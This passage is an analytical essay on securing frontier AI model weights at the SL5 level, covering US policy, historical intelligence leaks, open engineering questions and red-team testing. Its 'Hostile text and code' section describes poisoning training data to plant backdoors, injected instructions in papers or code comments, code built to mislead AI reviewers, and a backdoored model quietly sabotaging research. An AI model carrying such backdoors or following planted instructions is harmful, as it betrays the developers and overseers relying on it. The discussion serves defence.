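A year later, NIST was still at an early stage. It held a two-day workshop in July 2026, organised with the Pentagon's supercomputing programme, then published a draft analysis of AI data centre security for comment until 25 September. The draft examines threats and gaps and outlines possible solutions, but it isn't yet a standard that anyone could use to accredit a building.

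The Pentagon has requested $29.5 billion for the 2027 fiscal year, partly for "highly secure data centers" and AI supercomputers that the government would own (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*). The request is on the scale of Nevo's third step, but the published description does not commit the Pentagon to SL5.

Congress may not provide the money. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* gives a larger figure, $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, as part of a separate $350 billion package that the Senate could pass by a simple majority. Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of the administration's requests into the ordinary budget, but the priorities MeriTalk names are missile defence, autonomous systems and munitions, not AI data centres. Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the defence spending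 panel, said Congress was "out of time" for the separate package, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. Democrats then won both houses in November, so the package looks even less likely to pass after the new Congress meets in January.

Defence legislation has moved in small steps. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for 2026 introduced security requirements for the AI that the Pentagon buys, covering hardware and supply chains as well as software. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, published by ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for the act's AI provisions, says the requirements set baseline protections against threats such as model theft.

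Several proposals for the 2027 act or alongside it go further:

- Harrigan (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, asked the Pentagon to assess the value of a single, highly secure project, under its own leadership, to develop artificial general intelligence. It would also consider borrowing from the rules for nuclear secrets.
- The Senate Armed Services Committee wants a strategy for private data centres on military bases.
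- A House proposal would bar companies from building data centres on military land if the equipment contains parts made in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.
- A Senate bill, published by GovInfo, lists the theft of weights among the incidents it covers at companies that supply frontier models to the Pentagon.

The ban on foreign parts would address a real weakness, but an Army official told Federal News Network (*House NDAA provision could derail Army data center projects*, 2026) that Congress should encourage companies to build on secure federal land, not drive them away. If China makes most of the world's transformers, a complete ban could leave the bases with no data centres.

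Negotiators were still working on the 2027 act on 1 December, when *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described a push to add chip export limits to it. In October, President Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Clayton and gave it 120 days to recommend how to oversee AI, so its report is due around the start of February 2027. The force is considering mandatory incident reports from AI companies, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The government does not appear to have announced a decision to build an SL5 facility.

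### Britain, the EU and China

Britain has something close to an advisory partnership. Its National Protective Security Authority and National Cyber Security Centre, which are both parts of intelligence agencies, advise companies. In 2024 the government also classed data centres as critical national infrastructure.

The European Union relies more on law. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models and the infrastructure they run on. But member states remain responsible for national security, so the EU itself couldn't supply most of the secret help that SL5 needs.

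China's government has more power over its companies and citizens. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. But Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so for those models the state can protect only people and methods.

### Should the state be this involved?

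Supporters argue that the state has capabilities that no company could buy. Nevo thinks a highly secure AI data centre is unlikely to be built without government support. A shared site could also ease competitive pressure, because no company would fall behind by being the only one to pay for SL5.

The strongest reason for caution is that a government guarding the most capable models may also want to decide what they do. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that the Pentagon wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". After a contract dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and TechSpot reports that Anthropic challenged the label in court. A company whose weights were already in a government building would find it harder to refuse the government's demands.

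Supporters can reply that Anthropic came under this pressure while it held its own weights, so keeping the government out of the data centre doesn't remove the government's leverage. They can also propose splitting the powers. One department could guard the site while the company kept the keys, and a law could set out who may order the use of a model and for what. Nevo's proposal doesn't specify who would decide this, and Congress should settle it before anyone builds full-scale facilities.

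Secrecy makes abuse harder to detect. Biddle reports that The Intercept had to sue to obtain the military's contracts with AI companies. Some secrecy is necessary, since a published list of sensors and guard routes would help a thief. But the government could still disclose what a site costs, who runs it and what kinds of work its models do, and let congressional committees inspect the rest.

Many researchers worry more about delay. Mitch and colleagues warn that officials may lack the expertise to keep rules up to date, and that companies may do only what a checklist requires. Supporters answer that most research could stay outside the government's site, at least while the site only runs finished models, but this answer no longer works if training has to move there too.

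The Pentagon might also not be cautious enough. Lawfare quotes its AI strategy: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy also creates a board to remove barriers. An organisation with those priorities may not be the best choice to enforce rules that slow everyone's work, which is an argument for putting the Department of Energy in charge.

Developers would probably also lose foreign researchers, because only citizens can get clearances. Under Nevo's plan, only vetted people needed to run the facility could enter it, so foreign staff might still work with the model through a restricted connection. That access would be much harder to arrange if the government classified the weights.

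The last objection is that foreign states break into governments too. IAPS, which wants governments to do more, accepts that this happens frequently, even to high-security systems. Supporters need only show that a state can stop thieves better than a company can by itself. If three companies have equally good models and each has a 20 per cent chance of losing its weights, a foreign state has a 49 per cent chance of getting at least one model. If all three move to a shared site with a 10 per cent chance of theft, and keep no copies elsewhere, the foreign state's chance falls to 10 per cent, though it might then get all three. But 10 per cent may be far too optimistic if the shared site is no safer than an intelligence agency's own networks.

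## If intelligence agencies are breached, can this level be reached at all?

The CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) all vet their staff, guard their buildings and keep their secret networks apart from the internet. All three have still lost secrets they badly wanted to keep. A pessimist about SL5 can argue as follows:

1. Intelligence agencies already apply most of the measures that SL5 requires.
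2. They have lost some of their most closely guarded secrets anyway.
3. An AI company has less experience, weaker legal powers and more reason to hurry, so it will lose its weights too.

RAND's experts ranged from this view to the belief that SL3 is already enough, and RAND doesn't say how many held each position. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, and about what weaker attackers can do. They also agreed more about which measures belong in each benchmark than about which ones contribute most to security, so even an expert who accepts the SL5 benchmark may not be able to tell a company what it could safely leave out. Nobody can settle the dispute by experiment, and the agencies' record is the closest available evidence.

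### How the secrets got out

The best-known American losses look like this. (Peter Williams ran a unit of a defence contractor that sold hacking tools to the US government and its allies. The others worked for the government or on its sites.)

| Case | Route out | Amount taken | Time before discovery | Control that was missing or failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Hanssen, FBI (1979–2001) | Papers and disks left at hiding places for Russian officers | About 6,000 pages | Over 20 years | Checks on his money and his computer searches |
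| Aldrich Ames, CIA (1985–94) | Papers carried out in shopping bags | Thousands of pages | Nine years | Follow-up on his sudden wealth |
| Harold Martin, NSA and other agencies (late 1990s–2016) | Papers and files taken home | Disputed | Nearly 20 years | Searches at the exit |
| Edward Snowden, NSA (2012–13) | Files copied to portable drives | Perhaps 1.5 million documents | Nearly a year | A second person to watch administrators |
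| Shadow Brokers, NSA (2016) | Never publicly established | A collection of hacking tools | Perhaps three years | Unknown |
| Joshua Schulte, CIA (2016) | Backups copied from a separate network | 180 GB to 34 TB | Nearly a year | Monitoring and control of portable drives |
| Jack Teixeira, Air National Guard (2022–23) | Notes, then photographs of printed pages | Hundreds of documents | Over a year | Supervisors' duty to report him |
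| Peter Williams, L3Harris (2022–25) | Files copied to a portable drive | Parts of at least eight hacking tools | About three years | Any check on the man in charge |

Except perhaps for the Shadow Brokers, everyone in the table already had access. In several cases, somebody had noticed that something was wrong.

Ames is the most embarrassing example. The CIA Inspector General found that he carried secret papers out of CIA buildings in shopping bags, left classified files on a subway train and walked openly into the Soviet embassy. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), he earned less than $70,000 a year and paid cash for a $540,000 house. A colleague reported his new wealth in 1989, and an investigator found several large cash transactions but didn't think they meant much. A later background check raised more questions,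 but nobody gave its findings to the polygraph examiners who passed him in 1991. By the time the FBI arrested him, his betrayals had led to the deaths of at least ten sources and compromised more than 100 operations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Underlining a Monumental CIA Snafu*. The Inspector General concluded that the search took so long "not because he was careful and crafty" but because the CIA's effort was inadequate.

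The FBI did no better with Hanssen. His brother-in-law, who also worked for the FBI, reported in 1990 that Hanssen had unexplained cash. The FBI didn't follow up, and later spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer instead. It identified Hanssen only after buying the file on him from a former Russian intelligence officer.

Schulte's case, usually called Vault 7 after the name WikiLeaks gave the files, is closer to a theft of weights because he took a whole archive at once. He wrote hacking tools for the CIA and had helped administer its developers' network. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* summarises the court record. In April 2016 Schulte restored his own administrator rights over a project the CIA had removed him from. His managers noticed, ordered the rights revoked and warned him, but he had secretly left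 an administrator session open. On 20 April, after his colleagues had left the office, he used that session to restore his rights, break into the backups, copy the archive and delete hundreds of log files.

The CIA learned that its hacking tools had been stolen when WikiLeaks announced in March 2017 that it had them. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) describes a network on which users shared administrator passwords, could read old data indefinitely, faced no effective controls on portable drives and were not monitored. According to the report, the CIA might still not have known about the theft if a state had taken the data and kept it secret.

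Snowden was also an administrator. The House Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Committee Approves Snowden Report* (2016) says that he began downloading documents two weeks after a reprimand and took 1.5 million of them. The Intercept's *House Intel Panel Blasts Snowden in New Report* (2016) describes that figure as likely to be among the report's more controversial claims. The NSA learned of the theft at about the time the newspapers did.

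The Shadow Brokers, an unidentified group, began offering NSA hacking tools for sale in August 2016. Criminals and states soon used some of them. One tool helped spread WannaCry, which infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, and NotPetya, which did an estimated $10 billion of damage. Nobody has publicly shown how the group got the tools, but two people had taken large amounts of NSA material home at about the right time. One was Martin, though the judge who sentenced him acknowledged that there was no evidence he meant to pass anything on (DW's *Ex-NSA contractor jailed over stolen data* (2019)). The other was Nghia Pho, an NSA employee who removed "massive troves" of secret material (U.S. Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Prison*). Newspapers reported that Russian hackers later took files from Pho's home computer, which would mean that a foreign state obtained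 NSA files without recruiting a spy.

Teixeira's supervisors caught him taking notes on secret intelligence in September 2022 and told him to stop, but they didn't report him properly and he carried on until the following spring. Williams had more power than any of the others. He could see all the activity on his company's secure network, and when the company began to suspect a leak, it put him in charge of the investigation.

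### Did the measures fail, or did nobody apply them?

The cases seriously weaken the pessimist's first premise. RAND's SL5 benchmark requires supervision for everyone who goes near the weights, however senior. But Schulte waited until he was alone, and no superior checked on Williams. The benchmark also calls for disabling most of the hardware's means of communication, but Schulte, Snowden and Williams could all plug in a drive. The CIA's network even lacked monitoring that RAND lists as an SL3 measure. The agencies were therefore well short of SL5 on the systems that leaked, whatever they did elsewhere.

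Most of these people were also much weaker opponents than a top-priority state operation. Ames and Hanssen volunteered to spy, and Snowden, Schulte and Teixeira seem to have acted alone. RAND puts disgruntled employees in its third class of attacker, two below the top. Agencies that couldn't stop these people would presumably have done worse against an operation with 1,000 people and $1 billion.

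A pessimist can accept all this and still expect an AI company to repeat the CIA's failure. The CIA had every reason to protect its hacking tools, decades of practice and the power to send thieves to prison for 40 years, yet it did not apply measures that, according to the CIA report, it knew were necessary. An AI company will probably write down a strict rule, find that the rule stops people from working, adopt something much weaker and treat the two as equivalent. On this view, the measures most likely to be weakened are full isolation and tight limits on suppliers, because they would interfere most with the business.

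There is a lot of evidence for this version. The CIA's report blames a culture that too often "prioritized creativity and collaboration at the expense of security", which could easily describe an AI company. Three years after Snowden's disclosures, the House Intelligence Committee was still worried that the NSA and the other agencies hadn't done enough to prevent another leak. Formal approval didn't stop Schulte either. The network he stole from had been certified and accredited, and it met all the CIA's requirements at the time. Certification is probably even less reliable when a company certifies its own buildings, as the SL5 draft standard allows.

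But the argument is now about whether organisations carry out strict measures, and a company can test whether it does. For instance, it could regularly pay somebody to try to carry a marked drive out of the building. Guards who catch 90 per cent of attempts have a 28 per cent chance of catching 12 in a row, so a year of monthly tests without a failure proves little. After 29 catches in a row, the company could be about 95 per cent confident that the guards catch at least 90 per cent of attempts. Guards that good would probably have stopped Schulte. The tests are much weaker evidence that the guards would stop a state that has studied them for years, and no evidence about routes nobody thought of testing.

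### Are weights like secret documents?

An analyst has to read a document to use it, and can then repeat it, copy it by hand or photograph it. But someone using a model doesn't need to see any of its weights, so software can stand between the user and the weights. RAND likewise says that most uses don't require flexible access to read the full weights.

The size of the weights also rules out the simplest methods. Reading the 500 billion weights of a 1 TB model aloud at one per second would take nearly 16,000 years. Photographing pages or screens, as Teixeira did, would also be too slow. If each photograph captured 2.5 KB, a thief would need 24 million of them to get the 60 GB that might be enough for a useful copy. At one every five seconds, that would take almost four years without a break.

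However, large amounts of data do leave secure buildings. The CIA's lowest estimate of what Schulte took, 180 GB, is three times those 60 GB. A drive that writes 100 MB per second could copy that in half an hour, but would need nearly four days for the highest estimate, 34 TB. Since the theft took place in one evening, the lower figure is probably closer, unless he had much faster equipment. Martin's case is weaker evidence than it looks. Prosecutors first said that the FBI had found 50 TB in his possession, but Associated Press (2019) reports that they later revised this "significantly downward".

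The same CIA report offers rare evidence that size can help protect data. It judges, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks never obtained a folder containing the finished versions of all the tools. That folder was better protected, and at several terabytes it was harder to copy out. The reasoning is indirect, since it relies partly on the fact that WikiLeaks published older versions when newer ones would have been more useful. Still, the folder was about as large as a frontier model, and it seems that a thief with administrator rights and an evening alone did not take it.

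Agencies also have to share secrets internally and with each other. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, investigators blamed them for keeping information from each other, and the agencies responded by giving more people access. In 2013 well over a million Americans held Top Secret clearances. If one in 100,000 of them stole secrets on a large scale each year, there would be more than ten such thefts a year. At the same rate, 40 custodians would produce one every 2,500 years. The real risk would be much higher because a foreign state would target those 40 people, but a company with 40 custodians still has an easier job than an agency with tens of thousands of people reading its secrets.

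In other ways, the theft of weights is worse than the theft of an agency's files. Someone who steals a tenth of the files gets a tenth of the agency's secrets, but a useful copy of a model gives the thief nearly everything the model can do. An agency can also undo some of the damage. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*, on Martin's case, explains that the government often has to treat stolen material as compromised and change or abandon the programmes involved. That is expensive, but it makes some of the stolen material useless, whereas a company can't make a stolen model stop working.

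Stealing a research idea is almost exactly like stealing a document, so the intelligence agencies' record of breaches is a good reason to doubt that any company could keep a valuable training method from a determined state for long.

### The breaches nobody hears about

As with attacks on air-gapped networks, the public record leaves out the defenders' successes, so an analysis based only on famous leaks would miss them. During the Second World War, Britain read a large share of Germany's encrypted messages. Thousands of people worked on this at Bletchley Park, yet Germany never found out, and the public didn't learn of it until the 1970s.

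Bletchley Park also had a Soviet spy, John Cairncross, who passed decrypted messages to Moscow. The secret was kept from Germany but not from the Soviet Union, and for decades hardly anyone knew about the Soviet leak. Agencies today have presumably lost some secrets that they believe they are still keeping. Even failures an agency knows about can stay hidden from the public. Senator Ron Wyden obtained the redacted excerpts of the Vault 7 report from the Justice Department after they were used as evidence in court, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

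The public cases therefore show that failure is common enough to plan for, but not how often agencies fail.

### How long does the secret have to last?

Britain needed to keep its codebreaking secret from Germany for only about five years. Much of the disagreement about SL5 comes from people using words such as "secure" without saying for how long.

One reasonable target is for a top-priority operation to fail 80 to 90 per cent of the time over two years. If the risk is the same each year, this allows a yearly chance of theft of about 5 to 11 per cent. Neither pessimists nor optimists about this target have measurements to support their view. Pessimists would say that nobody can achieve even 80 per cent for a file in daily use, and that RAND's measures leave out many of the methods spies normally use. Optimists would say that the target is difficult but achievable, though companies may soon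 need to resist even larger operations than RAND had in mind.

How long the weights must be protected matters as much as the annual risk of theft. If that risk is 3 per cent, the weights have a 94 per cent chance (0.97 × 0.97) of staying safe for two years, but only a 74 per cent chance of staying safe for ten. The last column of the table assumes that a rival state would build an equally good model on its own in two years. Stealing the weights after 18 months would then save it only six months.

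| Chance of theft each year | Safe after 2 years | Safe after 5 years | Safe after 10 years | Average lead lost, out of 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 94% | 86% | 74% | 0.7 months |
| 10% | 81% | 59% | 35% | 2.4 months |
| 30% | 49% | 17% | 3% | 6.8 months |

Even the bottom row is much better than a theft on the model's first day, which would erase the whole 24-month lead. A company that can't prevent theft may still delay it until the model is no longer worth much. But the result is only an average, and a company whose model is stolen early would still lose nearly all of its lead. If the main worry is a dangerous ability, such as helping to make weapons, the shelf life is longer and lasts until others have the ability anyway or defences against it are ready.

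Making theft harder can also count as success. If only a top-priority operation can steal a company's model weights, most states can't steal them, and the few that can have to give up something else to do it. This is a gain even if RAND's most pessimistic experts are right that such an operation would succeed.

The table assumes a fixed yearly risk, which is probably wrong. An attacker may need three years to recruit a custodian or corrupt a supplier. The first model will be out of date by then, but the attacker can immediately start stealing the newer models in the same building. If a company finishes a new model every six months, a spy who isn't caught for nine years, as Ames wasn't, could steal 18 of them, compared with two if he were caught after one year. Detection can't bring back a stolen model, but it protects the next one, so a company shouldn't judge its security only by whether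 the current weights are safe.

Detecting a theft also gives other people time to prepare. If a government knows that a rival has a model that is good at hacking, it can hurry to repair the systems the model is most likely to be used against. A pessimist who expects the model to be stolen anyway would put most of the effort into such preparation. He would also expect companies to resist, because preparing for a theft means admitting that their defences may fail. To get around this, the company and the government could set a date in advance, say two years after a model is finished, from which they assume that the most capable rival states have a copy, whether or not anyone has noticed a theft.

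## Which parts still have to be invented or defined?

Some parts of SL5 only need someone to choose a number. Others need buildings and equipment that engineers roughly know how to design but have never built for AI. At least two need research results that may never come: a reliable way to detect hostile content in a model's data, and a proof that permitted operations can't be combined to leak the weights.

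A committee can settle a number in a few months, and a building takes money and a few years, but nobody can schedule a discovery. A company therefore needs a design that still works if the discovery isn't made. Thiergart and colleagues list most of these items as open questions in the SL5 draft standard.

| Open item | What is missing | Consequence for now |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on data leaving a weight enclave | A number | Designers can't decide which systems must be inside the enclave |
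| Separation of enclaves by rack, room or building | A decision | Architects can't finish the floor plan |
| Grade of encryptors, and how to arrange spares | A decision | Companies may buy equipment that turns out to be too weak |
| Shielding levels | A decision | Builders have to choose the most expensive option or gamble |
| Full-scale secure training site | Construction and trials | Estimates of cost and lost productivity are guesses |
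| AI chips that meet the draft | A product | Guards and seals have to make up for weak chips |
| Detection of hostile content | A discovery | The company has to assume that some gets in |
| Proof about combined operations | A discovery | Researchers get fewer ways to examine the model |
| Training with very rare exchanges between sites | Probably a discovery | A protected model has to fit into one facility |

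These decisions affect both staffing and security. Suppose a company has four weight enclaves. If the enclaves can be separate racks in one room, about ten custodians can keep the required two people there around the clock. If each enclave needs its own room, the company needs about 40 custodians, which gives a spy more potential recruits, though each could reach only one enclave.

Encryptors involve a similar trade-off. They should "fail closed", meaning that a broken one stops all traffic instead of letting it through unencrypted. If two encryptors in series are each down 0.1 per cent of the time, the link is down for about 17 hours a year. A second pair in parallel would reduce that to about two minutes, but would give an attacker two pairs to try.

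The full-scale training site is the largest piece of missing engineering. For scale, Project Rainier, a site in Indiana that Amazon runs for Anthropic, has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws an estimated 751 megawatts, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026). Racks of AI chips use up to 250 kilowatts each, and older data centres can't run them without being rebuilt. Converting an existing secure government facility, one of the options Nevo wants officials to study, may therefore save less than hoped. The new commercial sites are also a difficult starting point, since IAPS judges that they are not on track to withstand advanced state attacks.

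### Hostile text and code

An attacker who can't connect to an air-gapped network can still publish a harmful web page, research paper or program and wait for the company to copy it onto the network.

Such content can do damage in several ways. Poisoned training data gives a model a hidden behaviour, often one that appears only in response to a certain trigger. A research paper or code comment can contain instructions that a model follows when it processes the text. Code can also be written to mislead an AI model that reviews it for flaws. Thiergart and colleagues warn that one attacker might tamper with both the software and the data so that each attack makes the other more effective.

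Poisoning a model takes only about 0.001 per cent of its training data, according to 2025 slides by Vassilev, a researcher at NIST, whereas people used to hope that a large training set would dilute the poison. In a set of 10 trillion tokens, 0.001 per cent is still 100 million tokens.

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that the attacker may need far less. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more data. About 250 poisoned documents, or 420,000 tokens, were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Help Net Security describes poisoning with this near-constant number of documents as a cheap way to sabotage a rival country's AI.

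The backdoor only made the models write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Nobody knows whether 250 documents would be enough to backdoor a much larger model, or to teach a behaviour as complicated as helping a thief without being noticed. The air gap also prevents the attacker from questioning the model to see whether the poison worked, though he may find out anyway if the company sells a weaker model trained on the same data.

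Screening has to be very good to stop an attacker who needs only 250 planted documents to get through. The filter must catch more than three-quarters of them if he plants 1,000, and more than 99.75 per cent if he plants 100,000. In a set of 10 billion documents, a filter that wrongly flags one in 1,000 would also produce 10 million false alarms, and checking each for a minute would take one person about 83 working years.

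For ordinary web text, the company can discard everything the filter flags and lose a thousandth of its data. The draft allows people to review only a sample of the flagged items, which would be enough to check that the filter works. But neither step helps a researcher who needs a particular program or paper that the filter flagged, so code will probably be a bigger problem than web text.

The 2025 evidence on detection is mostly discouraging. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities tested 12 published defences against malicious instructions, including filters that scan a model's input. According to the original papers, almost no attacks succeeded against most of these defences. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. A state would adapt its attacks too, especially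 if it could buy the same filter and practise on it.

Some harmful training data may look innocent. In another 2025 experiment, a model that researchers had made to favor owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists came to favor owls more too. The preference transferred only when both models came from the same starting model, which an outsider normally wouldn't have. This transfer is more worrying for a company that uses one of its own models to write training data for the next, because a backdoor might pass between them without any suspicious text for a filter to find.

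A company can also examine the finished model. Anthropic once trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, and the one that could only talk to the model failed. Researchers in a weight enclave would have the same kind of access as the successful teams. But the teams in the experiment knew there was something to look for, and a backdoor that stays inactive until a secret trigger appears would be harder to find.

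Under the draft, companies should keep samples of hostile content and record which filter version checked each item, so they can rescan old data when filters improve. If a better filter finds poison in last year's data, the company will have to decide whether to retrain a model that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Until detection improves, the safest assumption is that some hostile content will reach the model. The limit on outgoing data still gives the weights some protection if the model has a backdoor. It doesn't protect the company's research, because the model could damage that research by quietly writing flawed experiments, without sending anything out.

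### Can permitted operations leak the weights together?

A company can check each operation its AI chips are allowed to perform, but it can't check every sequence of operations one by one. With 100 approved operations, there are 10^20 possible sequences of ten, and a computer that checked a billion sequences a second would need about 3,000 years to get through them.

A mathematical proof could cover all the sequences at once, but someone first has to define what it should prove. It would have to show that the output reveals no more than a set amount about the weights, rather than nothing at all, because every useful answer depends on the weights and so reveals a little about them. Nobody knows how much a thief needs, so nobody can yet set that amount.

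A site that only answers questions could avoid most of this difficulty by approving one fixed sequence. If a fixed sequence is impractical for research, the researchers may have to use only a short list of standard measurements, or the company will have to rely on the outgoing limit to contain whatever leaks.

### Training at two isolated sites

The best argument against the draft's ban on network links between weight enclaves is that governments have sent secrets over long encrypted lines for decades. But John Walker, a communications specialist, sold US Navy encryption keys to the Soviet Union from the late 1960s until 1985, which let the Soviets read an estimated million or more encrypted messages. A third encryptor would do little to stop someone like Walker unless different people held the keys to each device.

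Someone who taps a cable can also record the traffic and store it until he gets a key or finds a flaw. That matters less if the model is obsolete by then. A fast link therefore seems easier to justify for a model that needs protection for two years than for one that needs it for ten.

Without a link, couriers have to carry the data on encrypted disks. For example, two equal sites six hours apart by road might exchange a 1 TB model. Writing and reading a disk at 1 GB per second takes about half an hour in total, and security checks at both ends might take another hour and a half. If both couriers leave at the same time, each exchange would take eight hours.

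Suppose that the run needs 100 days of computing at each site, in steps of 20 seconds, and that both sites pause during each exchange. One site alone would need 200 days.

| Exchange of disks | Steps between exchanges | Total waiting time | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every step, as in ordinary training | 1 | 394 years | 394 years |
| Every 2.8 hours of computing | 500 | 288 days | 388 days |
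| Every day of computing | 4,320 | 33 days | 133 days |
| Every week of computing | 30,240 | 5 days | 105 days |

The second site saves time only if the sites compute for more than eight hours between exchanges. But the longer they work separately, the more their two versions of the model differ, and the less useful it is to combine them. The table doesn't include that loss of quality.

Google DeepMind's 2023 DiLoCo method gives some reason for hope. Each site trains its own copy of the model for about 500 steps before the sites combine their changes. In small models, this worked about as well as exchanging data at every step. A 2025 follow-up study found that the method also worked well in models of up to 10 billion parameters. Exchanging data once a day would mean training for nearly nine times as many steps between exchanges, with a model perhaps 50 times larger.

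The sites could also keep training while the disks are in transit. They would lose no time, but each update would be about 1,440 steps out of date when it arrived. Nobody seems to have published a test with a delay that long. Reinforcement learning may tolerate the delay better if each attempt at a task already takes the model hours.

These disks would carry changes to the weights, not the weights themselves, so one stolen disk would probably be of little use. A thief who knew the starting weights and copied every disk sent in either direction could rebuild the model. If the company made 100 exchanges, or 200 journeys, and each journey had a one in 1,000 chance of theft, it would have an 18 per cent chance of losing at least one disk. That risk is tolerable only because a thief would probably need more than one disk.

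A company may be able to avoid the problem for some years by building one very large site. Project Rainier already has hundreds of thousands of processors in one place, though in many buildings. The draft requires each enclave to be in a "single physical facility" but does not specify whether a campus counts. Its rules on alarmed conduit mention links between buildings, so a campus may count. If so, defining "single physical facility" would solve much of what now looks like a research problem.

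### Who is working on this, and by when?

Nevo's plan covers five areas: software, hardware, people, facilities, and what he calls integrated security operations, meaning government-run test attacks and counterintelligence. He wants the White House to coordinate the work over two or three years, but thinks each part is worth starting without waiting for the rest. Only the three steps towards a full-scale facility must happen in order. He wants government research agencies to bring new hardware protections to at least Technology Readiness Level 5, roughly the point at which a component has worked in realistic conditions but is still several stages short of a product.

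The Institute for Security and Technology lists the SL5 Task Force's deliverables as a draft standard, a roadmap, working prototypes of new security measures, and proposals for joint research with agencies such as DARPA. The draft standard has already been published.

*Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, an undated recruitment page from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, says the Task Force will build a prototype SL5 data centre "this year" with frontier AI companies. The page advertises for people to test the building's physical security and measure how well air gaps work. Another MATS page, *Guy*, describes mock SL5 data centres as already in progress. Neither page gives results, and as of December 2026 it is unclear how far the prototypes have got.

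The target date has moved a little. In May 2025 Thiergart spoke of giving companies the option of SL5 within three years, so by mid-2028, and ideally sooner. The target in the draft standard is 2028 or 2029. The promised time for switching SL5 on has also changed, from "3–6 months" on the Institute's page to six months in the draft.

Government standards are further behind. NIST's July 2026 draft covers only the computing environment. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling controls, suppliers and staff to a separate initiative, so it doesn't yet address much of what makes SL5 different. NIST's agenda for its workshop that month includes some of these subjects (NIST, 2026). Cosio of the SL5 Task Force spoke on AI705, a planned supplement to ICD 705 for AI data centres. AI705 might settle some of the questions about shielding and offices.

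RAND's secure inference data center is meant to reach SL5. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), also from RAND, sets out 262 controls against organised criminals and insiders, and estimates that a company could put them in place in six to 12 months. If SL3 alone can take a year, a company that wants to switch on SL5 in six months will have to do nearly all the work beforehand.

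If a secure data centre takes two years to build and SL5 takes another six months to switch on, a company that wants to be ready at the end of 2029 would have to start building by mid-2027. Someone therefore has to settle the shielding, the separation of enclaves and the floor plan in the next six months. To be ready at the end of 2028, the company should have started in mid-2026.

Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028, the situation their standard is meant for. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks SL5 will probably come too late for this unless companies and governments change course. That seems right, given how many decisions are still open.

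### How could anyone test the result?

Companies usually test their security by asking a group, called a red team, to attack them. A red team of ten people working for eight weeks puts in about one and a half person-years. A top-priority state operation with 1,000 people working for three years puts in 3,000 person-years, about 2,000 times as much, and also has secret tools.

A red team proves much less by failing to get in than by getting in and exposing a real weakness. Suppose the defenders stopped eight of Nevo's quarterly government attacks in a row, over two years. The chance that another attack of the same strength would succeed could still be as high as 31 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. Getting that figure down to 10 per cent would take over seven years without a successful attack, and by then the company would have replaced most of its equipment.

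Testers would learn more if they started with what a state might already have. The company could give them an administrator's login, the building plans and control of a server inside the enclave, and see whether the remaining defences keep the weights in. To test RAND's eight layers, it could switch off seven in a copy of the system that holds no real weights, and have the testers attack the eighth. This makes up for the testers' lack of zero-days by starting them where a zero-day would get them. These tests still won't reveal a method of attack that nobody on the defending side has imagined.

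Engineers can measure some parts without a red team. They can send data through the outgoing limiter as fast as possible and measure how much gets through, or put a transmitter inside a shielded rack and check for its signal outside. They can plant altered circuit boards among new deliveries, and poisoned documents among new training data, to see how many the inspectors and filters catch. But a filter that catches every known kind of poisoned data may miss a new kind, and Thiergart and colleagues don't yet know how to certify such a filter.

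RAND's definition requires only a plausible claim, so all this testing would ultimately produce an argument. For each of RAND's 38 attack methods, a company could write down the intended defence, the evidence for it, and the conditions under which it would fail. Independent experts with security clearances could then look for flaws in the argument. The public would probably see only their verdict, because the details would help a thief.

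The mock data centres are a good place to begin, since testers can damage them without putting a real model at risk. But a year without incidents at a mock site would be weak evidence that it could withstand a state attack, because states have no reason to use their best methods on a building with nothing worth stealing.
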